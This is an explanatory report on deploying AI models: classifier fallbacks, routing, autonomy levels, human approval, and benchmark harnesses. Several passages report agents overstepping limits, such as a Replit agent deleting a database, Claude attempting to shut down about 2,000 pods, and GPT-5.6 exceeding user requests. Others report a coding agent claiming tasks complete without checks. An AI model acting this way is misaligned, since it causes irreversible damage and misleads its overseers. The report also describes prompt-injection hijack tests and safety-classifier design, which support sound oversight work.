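Developers who build their own software on Anthropic's models have to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that each request needs its own fallback setting. If a company adds the setting to the main chat window but forgets the retry button, a blocked retry comes back marked as a refusal but with the status code that normally indicates success. Software that checks only the status code may then treat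 the request as finished. If a company runs several agents in one session, only the agent whose request was refused switches to the weaker model.

### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are dangerous. Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. If the developer reroutes every flagged request, it reroutes 950 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the rerouted requests are dangerous.

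The classifier isn't especially bad. Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If *b* is the share of all requests that are dangerous, *r* the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged requests that are dangerous = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

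For half of the flagged requests to be dangerous, the developer would have to reduce *f* from 1% to just under 0.1% without missing more attacks.

Checking requests in two stages can reduce the number of harmless ones rerouted. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are dangerous, and a topic classifier passes 95% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones to a reasoning monitor. If the monitor flags 95% of the dangerous requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the developer reroutes about 900 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones, so 64% of the rerouted requests are dangerous. The two stages miss about 100 dangerous requests, compared with 50 for a single classifier that catches 95%. But the monitor's task is harder than a single classifier's, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones that look most like attacks. If it flagged 10% of those, only 15% of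 the rerouted requests would be dangerous.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of difficult cases. The monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model responses that it should have flagged. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the restricted categories. These percentages don't measure how often the monitor was wrong in everyday use. OpenAI had filled the test with borderline cases and past mistakes, which makes false alarms more likely, but the test probably also had a much higher share of dangerous requests than ordinary traffic, which makes any given flag more likely to be right.

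For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a difficult test and 94.8% of the biology cases. It also said that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. That increase could come from blocking more attackers, more legitimate users or both, so it doesn't show that the classifiers became more accurate.

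The formula also supports looser rules for verified defenders. If only one in 100,000 of their requests is dangerous, the classifier in the first example would flag more than 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Few defenders would tolerate so many false alarms, and the developer would gain little from the flagging.

### The cost of false alarms

A fallback model means a false alarm does less harm, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Developers can therefore use broader classifiers than they could if every flag led to a refusal. In the first example, the classifiers reroute about 10.5 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If each weaker answer costs a user $1, diverting one dangerous request costs users about $10.50. That is worthwhile if the request had even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a billion-dollar attack, because diverting it would prevent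 $1,000 of damage on average. This calculation assumes that the fallback model would help the attacker less than the original model would.

The average fallback rate also hides how unevenly fallbacks affect users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most users would rarely notice, but a biologist might find the model nearly useless for work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

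In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's revised standard, most of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, though Anthropic still didn't recommend it for professional biology research. Judging whether the change was safe also requires knowing how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, but Anthropic says only that it still generally triggers on them.

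Less is known about false alarms in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' models. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out. These complaints show that false alarms happen, but not how often.

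Users may also have to pay for requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues wrote that customers would not pay for the text they had sent if a classifier blocked the request before the model began to answer. By September, Anthropic was charging for such requests in biology and some other fields. It said the charge would disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these fields had the fewest false alarms. Blocked cybersecurity requests remained free if the model had not begun to answer. Charging for a blocked request makes sense when the user is probably an attacker, but a student whose harmless biology question is blocked also has to pay.

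### When is a stronger model worth its price?

A customer can make the decision about quality and cost with one inequality. Let *p*₁ be the stronger model's chance of success on a task, *p*₂ the weaker model's, and *V* the value of success compared with failure. The stronger model is worth using when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *V* > the extra cost of using it.

Suppose the stronger model succeeds on 92% of a company's tasks and the weaker one on 88%, and the stronger one costs $0.50 more per task. If a success is worth $20, the extra four percentage points are worth $0.80 per task, so the company should pay for the stronger model. If a success is worth only $5, they are worth $0.20, and the company should use the weaker one. The break-even point is $12.50 per success. The value of a success has to include the avoided cost of repairing a failure, which can be much larger than the value of the task itself.

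The company also needs to measure success separately for each type of task. A four-point average difference might mean that the models do equally well on 80% of tasks, while the stronger one is 20 points better on the rest. If each success is worth $5, using the stronger model for everything would still lose money, because it would add an average of $0.20 in value per task for an extra $0.50 in cost. Using it only for the difficult fifth would add $1 per task for the same extra cost.

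The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models differ more on clinicians' work than on general health questions. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, OpenAI reported scores of 60.5 for Sol, 57.7 for Terra and 55.7 for Luna. On the more general HealthBench, Sol and Terra both scored 57.0 and Luna 55.8. At OpenAI's announced prices, Sol costs twice as much as Terra for the same amount of text and five times as much as Luna. A company that answers patients' general questions might therefore see little reason to pay for Sol, while a hospital might find it worth the price. But OpenAI thinks that leading models are close to the best score HealthBench can reliably measure, so Sol and Terra may have tied because of a limit of the test. Both tests also grade answers against a list of criteria, so a company would still have to find out how many more patients or doctors got an answer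 they could use from the more expensive model.

### Routers and cascades

A company with a few clear types of task can write its routing rules by hand. With more varied requests, it can train a *learned router*, a small model that reads a request and predicts whether the cheaper of two models will handle it well enough. The router learns from past requests for which someone graded both models' answers. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024), a well-known early example, learned from people's choices between pairs of answers and cut costs by more than half in some tests without a loss of quality. In August 2025 OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast version of GPT-5 and one that reasoned for longer.

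In a *cascade*, the cheaper model answers first. Software or another model checks the answer, and the stronger model takes over if the answer fails. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used this method to match GPT-4, then the strongest model, on some tasks at up to 98% lower cost. Savings that large depend on a very wide gap in prices. If Sol and Luna use the same amount of text, a company choosing between them can save at most 80%, even by sending every request to Luna.

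A cascade depends on how well its check separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the cheaper model costs $0.10 per task and is right 88% of the time, the stronger one costs $0.60 and is right 92% of the time, and the check costs $0.02. The check accepts 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which leaves 14% of the tasks for the stronger model. If the stronger model solves 60% of those, the cascade matches its 92% success rate at an average cost of about $0.20 per task, roughly a third of the cost of using the stronger model alone.

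If the check accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the cascade still costs nearly $0.18 per task, but its success rate is only about 90% because many mistakes never reach the stronger model. Cascades therefore suit tasks with a cheap and reliable check, such as code that must pass a set of tests or invoices whose items must add up to the total. They suit agents less well if the cheaper model can take irreversible actions. In the online shop, the check would have to come before the agent issues a refund, because the shop can't easily get the money back.

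Learned routers don't have this problem, since they choose before either model acts, but they have less evidence. A short request can be difficult in ways that only a failed answer reveals. A company can use a router to send clearly difficult work straight to the stronger model and a cascade for the rest.

### Testing a route on real work

The shop could build a routing rule from its own records. Its staff would take a random sample of past refund requests, sort them by type, and run both models on each request in a copy of the database. They would record whether each decision was right and what it cost, including retries and the time a clerk spent on corrections. They would choose the rule using half of the sample and test it on the other half. To reliably detect a difference between 88% and 92% accuracy, they would need nearly 900 requests per model, though often fewer if both models handle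 the same ones.

Developers use a similar method to predict how a new model will behave. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allowed this, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to look for forbidden content. OpenAI predicted, for example, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. To test the method, OpenAI also replayed the conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with its actual behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

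The shop should run the same check before comparing models. If a replay with its current agent doesn't reproduce that agent's known success rate, the copied database or the grading probably differs from the real conditions, and the result for a new agent will be unreliable too.

A replay can't show how customers would have responded to a different answer, because the old conversation is fixed. The shop can get more current evidence by sending a copy of each live request to the new agent and comparing its decision with the one the customer received. The new agent must not reach the real payment system during this test, or some customers will get two refunds. If the results are good, the shop can let the new agent handle a small share of real requests and increase that share gradually.

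The shop also has to keep testing after it starts using the router. Once the router sends all address changes to the cheaper model, the shop no longer learns how the stronger one would have done. It can find out by sending a small random share of requests to the other model, though this means knowingly making a few poor choices. The shop should also repeat its fixed tests whenever a model, price, instruction or tool changes. A new model may have a higher success rate and still be a worse choice for some work. For instance, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks, though it rarely did so.

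The model that answers a request can change even when the requested model stays the same. A health company that tested Fable 5 in June would have found that Opus 4.8 answered most of its questions. By late August, Fable 5 answered many more of them itself, and Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. A routing rule based on the June results would have been out of date by then, even if the company had changed nothing.

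### When two models share a score

The fallback also affects published test results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several organisations' attempts to test Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Vals AI, which tests models for business use, published scores both with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and with those questions counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, so Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

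The higher figure reflects what a customer gets from the whole system, including the classifiers and Opus 4.8, while the lower one reflects what a customer gets without a fallback. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would do if it answered every question. The two scores were much closer on Vals AI's overall index, at 75.14% and 74.92%, presumably because it contained few flagged questions.

If a share *s* of requests goes to the fallback model, the score of the system is

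(1 − *s*) × the first model's score on the requests it answers + *s* × the fallback model's score on the rest.

The value of *s* depends on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis, another testing organisation, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its index. A firm that builds websites might see a lower rate, and a security firm a much higher one. If Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5 on the security firm's tasks, the published score would then overstate the performance that firm gets.

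Separating the results by model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifiers choose which tasks Opus 4.8 receives. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The tasks sent to Opus 4.8 may have been harder, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. To find out how much the fallback lowers the pass rate, testers would have to run both models on the same tasks without the classifiers, which ordinary customers can't do with Fable 5.

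Customers can record which model answered each request. Bricken and colleagues recommend taking this from each response's usage record, because analyses based on the model the customer requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. A security firm that finds Opus 4.8 answers nearly all its requests could send them to Opus 4.8 directly and get much the same answers without waiting for Fable 5's classifiers to block each request first.

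## How do evaluations decide what an agent may do without approval?

A company that has chosen a model for a job still has to decide how much of the job the model may do alone. The online shop could have its agent suggest a decision on each refund request, prepare refunds for a clerk to approve, or issue them without approval. The same model with the same tools could work in any of these ways, so the shop can't choose between them just by testing what the model can do.

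### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a decision its developers make, separate from its capability. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without user involvement, and name five levels after the user's role. The last column applies each level to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | In the shop |
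|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk decides each request and asks the agent for help when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the requests, and the clerk can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent works through the requests and asks the clerk's advice on unclear cases |
| 4 | Approver | The agent needs the clerk only when it is stuck or when a refund requires sign-off |
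| 5 | Observer | The agent settles everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

Autonomy is also separate from what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can do little damage. An agent that asks before every payment it makes from the company's bank account has little autonomy, even though its access could cause a lot of damage.

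A higher level of autonomy isn't always more dangerous than the one below it. Feng and colleagues describe two agents that try to earn money, one that acts alone and one that needs a simple approval from its user. If the user always approves, the risks are similar.

### How much help does the agent need?

Feng and colleagues propose using an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level. The testers choose a target score and first run the agent with no help. If it misses the target, they run it again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it succeeds. The least help it needs to reach the target determines its level. If the shop's target is 95%, an agent that scores 88% alone, 93% with approvals and 96% with advice would be level 3. Testers can save time by starting at the level they expect.

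Feng and colleagues only sketch this procedure and report no trial of it. It also conflicts somewhat with their argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, because the least help an agent needs is a measure of its ability. The shop could treat the result as an upper limit on autonomy and still choose a lower level. An agent that reaches 95% without help would count as level 5 even if its failures were all refunds to fraudsters, so the shop would need to examine the failures before allowing that level.

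In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measure the share of all tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task, which they call TCR@*k*. If a refund agent completes 12 of 20 tasks alone, four more with one approval each and two more with three approvals each, its TCR@0 is 60%, its TCR@1 is 80% and its TCR@3 is 90%. A shop that can give at most one approval per request would use the TCR@1 of 80%.

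Kolluri and colleagues tested agents on simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker might hide instructions in an email or a web page. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human involvement. Their own agent, built on the same model, completed 59.1% because it needed approval less often. It tracked which data came from untrusted sources and asked for approval only when such data might have influenced an action.

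A low number of interventions can also mean that each approval covers more. In one example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a list of ten jobs. The user can approve each job or declare the whole email trustworthy, which reduces ten interventions to one. This saves time, but one careless decision then affects all ten jobs. The measure also assumes that people approve the right actions. Kolluri and colleagues point out that their checks protect against hidden instructions but not against the model's own mistakes.

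### Two schemes that tie levels to evidence

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes that companies set how demanding an agent's evaluation must be by combining its autonomy with the harm it could do. On the autonomy scale, an A0 agent answers questions, an A1 agent drafts documents for a person to edit, and an A2 agent uses tools in a set workflow. An A3 agent works through many steps with human checkpoints, and an A4 agent acts on company systems within limits and people review its work afterwards. Consequences range from C1, internal and reversible, to C4, harm to customers, finances or regulatory standing. The company adds the two numbers, halves the sum and rounds up to get the required level of evaluation, from 1 to 4.

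If the shop's agent only drafts refund decisions (A1) but a mistake could harm customers (C4), the evaluation intensity is 3. The shop must grade at least 100 items, run tasks at least four times each and check how often every attempt at a task succeeds. If the agent issues the refunds itself (A4), the intensity is 4, which adds simulated attacks, independent validation and monitoring while the agent is in use.

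The company then sets two thresholds for each measure before seeing the results. An agent fails if it misses the lower threshold on any measure. If it reaches the higher threshold on every measure, the company can use it widely without extra controls. If its results fall in between, the company can use it with closer review or for fewer tasks. The evaluation covers the human reviewers as well as the software, so the company has to repeat it after changing how it reviews the agent's work.

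Ali and colleagues tried the scheme on three workflows at a global bank, but reported human-graded results for only one, drafting sections of credit memos at level A1. Google's Gemini 2.5 found 80% of the policy points it should have checked. It needed more than 80% to meet the higher threshold, so it got only conditional approval on that measure. Meta's Llama 4 found 95%. The bank hadn't recorded sample sizes, so nobody could calculate the confidence intervals the scheme requires. The results therefore illustrate the rule but don't justify a decision. Results at A2 were still pending, and the researchers hadn't yet tried the scheme on the more autonomous agents at A3 and A4.

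*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes levels for coding agents from L0 to L4. An L0 agent suggests code, and an L1 agent edits files while a person approves. An L2 agent hands back finished work without step-by-step approval, but every claim that a task is complete needs either evidence or a warning that there is none. L3 agents build on each other's work while people audit samples. At L4, an agent can merge and deploy code within a policy that people set. Each level has conditions that the agent must meet on a particular class of task. The agent automatically drops to a lower level if later tests or records of real work show that a measure has passed its limit, for instance after a model upgrade.

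The researchers, who work at Intel, haven't tested the levels or the demotion rule. They studied 45 sessions one of them ran with a coding agent between April and October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. L3 would require evidence for at least 95% of such claims, and this agent had it for 42.2%.

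Those figures are from one developer, and the software that produced them could detect only that a check had run, not whether the code had passed. It also missed anything the developer tested by hand. Still, the study gives a company something to measure before it stops approving each step. Neither scheme has yet provided a record of how well agents performed after earning a higher level.

### When is a review worth its cost?

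Suppose the shop now uses its agent to pay suppliers' invoices. A wrong payment costs $500 on average, and a clerk's review costs $3. The clerk catches 70% of the errors that reach them. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of errors the reviewer detects, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss per invoice is *eL*. With review, it is *e*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus *c* for the review itself. The shop should therefore keep the review while

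*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

At an error rate of 2%, a $3 review prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7 of losses on average, so it is worth doing. At 0.5%, it prevents only $1.75, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is about 0.86%. The cost of a review should include the delay and any correct payments that the clerk wrongly stops.

The rule only compares review with no review, so the shop also has to ask whether to use the agent at all. At a 2% error rate, errors cost an average of $10 per invoice without review. With review, the remaining errors and the reviewer together cost $6. If a clerk could handle the whole invoice for $5, the shop would be better off without the agent.

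Ali and colleagues use similar reasoning in their value model, which multiplies the error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Their annual formula, as printed, subtracts review time twice, once from the hours saved and again as a separate cost, which would make review look too expensive. They hadn't measured the share of errors that reviewers catch at the bank, but they suspect it is below 70% for unsupported statements in fluent, well-cited drafts and falls as errors become rarer.

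### Do people catch what they approve?

The largest published test of this concerns Claude Code, which required users to approve each command by default until August 2026. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. Testing whether users are checking requires giving them a request they should reject.

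Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous permission requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Kolluri and colleagues use the term *confirmation fatigue* for this effect, in which people who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading.

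If the shop's clerk caught only 13.6% of errors, a review at the 2% error rate would cost $3 and prevent an average of $1.36 in losses. Under the rule, the shop would stop reviewing, but the agent's errors would still cost it an average of $10 per invoice. The shop would need a better check, or it shouldn't let the agent make these payments.

Anthropic's alternative is *auto mode*, in which another model decides whether an action may go ahead. This classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

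The testers were working on somebody else's code where nothing could break, so developers protecting their own systems might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the testers would have had to be several times more careful to close the gap, and their results got worse with repetition, which real users also face. At least, a company can't assume that its approval step catches most errors.

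Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

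Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that may read files and make changes inside its project without a check, since developers can see and reverse those changes. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

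The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that people who carefully review every action might be less safe with auto mode.

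In an evaluation Anthropic paid for, outside testers also tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. In auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex. This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on the Claude models even without it. The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios. If we count only the scenarios as independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

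People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of the plans. These rejections may reflect a preference more often than an error in the plan, but users are at least reading the plans. When reviewers' attention is limited, a company will probably get more from asking them to approve one plan than from asking them to approve fifty individual steps.

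### Actions that need a fixed limit

The cost rule works poorly for irreversible actions. Suppose the agent could delete the shop's customer records, which would cost the shop $50 million. With the same reviewer, the rule would let the agent delete records without review once its error rate fell below about one in 12 million. The shop would need about 35 million runs without an error to show this. The $50 million is also a guess, and if the loss bankrupts the shop, savings on later reviews can't make up for it.

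For actions like this, the shop needs a limit that applies no matter how well the agent scores. It should build the limit into the tools, since the Replit agent described earlier deleted a database despite written instructions. The shop could set the payment tool to reject any sum above $1,000 and any change to a supplier's bank details, and give the agent no access to the delete function. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

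Limits should also cover the total number of actions an agent takes. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 *pods* (small groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Stopping one process can be routine, so a limit on single actions might have allowed this, but a cap on the number of actions per hour would have blocked it.

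The shop can often make an action reversible instead of forbidding it. If the bank holds each payment for a day, or the database keeps deleted records for a month, a mistake does much less harm and the ordinary rule applies again.

When a limit requires a person to approve an action, reviewers have to catch dangerous actions more reliably than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. That is reasonable if such requests are rare and reviewers know what is at stake, but even early in a session, only about one tester in six rejected the dangerous command. For a payment that could ruin the company, the shop might require two people to check the bank details separately.

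### Promoting and demoting one agent

A complete rule for the invoice agent must specify the work it covers. The shop could start with invoices of up to $1,000 from existing suppliers whose bank details haven't changed. It receives 200 of these a day.

During the trial, the agent prepares payments but can't send them. A clerk handles the same invoices without seeing the agent's answers, and the shop investigates every difference. The shop spreads 560 test invoices over a month, because invoices from three busy days might all be of the same kind. The agent passes if it makes at most one error. If its true error rate were at the break-even point of 0.86%, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would pass 89% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.5% would pass only 23% of the time, even though reviewing its work would cost more than it saved. The shop accepts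 this because a few more months of unnecessary reviews cost less than trusting a bad agent.

**Sampled review.** The agent now pays these invoices alone, and a clerk checks a random 20 a day against the order and the delivery note. If the error rate rose to 2%, the clerk's sample would have a 33% chance of including at least one wrong payment on the first day and an 87% chance within five days. At that rate, the agent would make four wrong payments a day, costing the shop $2,000 a day. If the shop can't afford a week of these losses, the clerk needs to check a larger sample.

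The test also covers the clerk. Ali and colleagues propose measuring reviewers by planting errors in the work they check. The shop could add 50 false invoices to the clerk's list over several months, marked in the system so that none are paid. If the clerk catches 35, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

**Wider permission.** After three months without problems, the shop might raise the limit to $2,500. The larger invoices need a separate trial because errors on them cost more. If the average loss is $1,250, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.34%, and the agent would need to process about 875 invoices without an error. The shop should change one thing at a time. If it raised the limit and admitted new suppliers in the same week, it would have trouble telling which change caused a rise in errors.

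The shop also decides in advance what will end the permission:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Two errors among the last 400 sampled invoices | A clerk approves every payment again |
| Any attempt to get round a limit | The shop suspends the agent and reads the record of what it did |
| A new model, tool or set of instructions | The agent repeats the trial |
| The clerk misses more than half of the planted errors | The shop pauses unreviewed payments until it has a reliable check |

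An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would have about a 6% chance of making two or more errors in a set of 400, so the first event will sometimes demote a good agent. At a 2% error rate, demotion is almost certain. The second event doesn't depend on a rate, because an agent that works around one limit may do the same with others. The third requires the shop to know when the model changes, including when a developer's classifiers pass a request to a fallback model. Feng and colleagues likewise suggest that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum autonomy level, and that a new tool or setting should invalidate the certificate.

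Demotion should be automatic, as Khan and Kumar K S propose, because the people who would otherwise decide may depend on the agent by then. Promotion can wait until someone has read the evidence. Claude Code already has a small version of automatic demotion. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve the agent's actions again. The user can restore the agent's autonomy by starting a new session, so the rule doesn't give the agent a lasting record.

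### How much autonomy people give, and how much they can review

Few people who use coding agents follow a rule like the shop's. Users loosen control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and more often as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study. Experienced users may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. That could be safer than approving from habit, provided they can see the trouble before it causes damage.

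Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session within the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that the agent had improved, though people checking less could also explain some of the drop in interventions. Anthropic says that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. But an agent that fails half the time on such tasks still needs someone to check its work, so people may be right to give it less autonomy.

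Official settings can also understate how much an agent can already do without approval. By June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let it run any command, or nearly any, without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so it adds a check for users who have them.

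As agents do more, people have more of their work to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of the code. Auto mode, which interrupts users less while the agent works, may add to the amount they have to review afterward. Among business customers who adopted it, its users completed about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed code changes), though more productive developers may have been more likely to choose it.

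Suppose a careful review of a payment takes three minutes, so one clerk can do 160 in an eight-hour day. The shop's agents now make 400 payments a day, of which eight are wrong. If the clerk hurries through all 400 and the share of errors caught falls from 70% to 30%, the clerk catches an average of 2.4 errors. Carefully reviewing a random 160 would catch about 2.2. If the shop can pick out the 160 riskiest payments, and these contain six of the eight errors, careful review would catch an average of 4.2. To pick them out, the shop needs records of which kinds of payment its agents have got wrong before, which it gets from reviewing a random sample. If it stops sampling to save the clerk's time, it will gradually lose the ability to tell which payments need human review.

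## When does a score misstate what a model can do?

The shop chose 560 test invoices so that a bad agent would rarely pass by luck. More invoices would reduce that chance further, but they wouldn't correct a mistake in the test itself. If the copied database showed the clerk's decision next to each invoice, the agent could get a perfect score by repeating those decisions, however many invoices there were. An inflated score like this is mainly a problem for a reliability gate, while a deflated score is mainly a problem for a dangerous-capability gate.

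### One model in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it received two very different scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

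The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter, it also kept the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves, and *compaction* condensed the record when it grew too long. This difference affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

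OpenAI had argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its staff investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's surprisingly low score. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the interface that offers both settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support it.

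The right score depends on the decision. Someone comparing models from several developers needs the 62.7% score, because ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for all of them. The 99.9% score is more informative for a customer whose own software retains reasoning and uses compaction. For a customer whose software does neither, the 99.9% is inflated, and an agent could pass a reliability gate using memory it won't have in deployment.

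For a dangerous-capability gate, the developer should use the highest score it can obtain, since an attacker can also choose the harness. Even the Provider Adapter may not produce that score. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. Astra wrote tools for each game, including a program that modelled how guards patrolled a maze. A test of hacking ability that gave the model nowhere to run code would miss its ability to build such tools.

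Changing the harness can also move a model's score across a threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a small program for AI chips. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness, below the eight-hour level, and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one, above the 40-hour level. No decision about Mythos Preview depended on this test, because recent models had saturated the suite it came from. If the test had still been part of a gate, the choice of harness would have determined the result.

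### Broken tasks and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the usual test of whether models can write software. Its 500 tasks come from real problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 public projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the sound ones.

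By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults.

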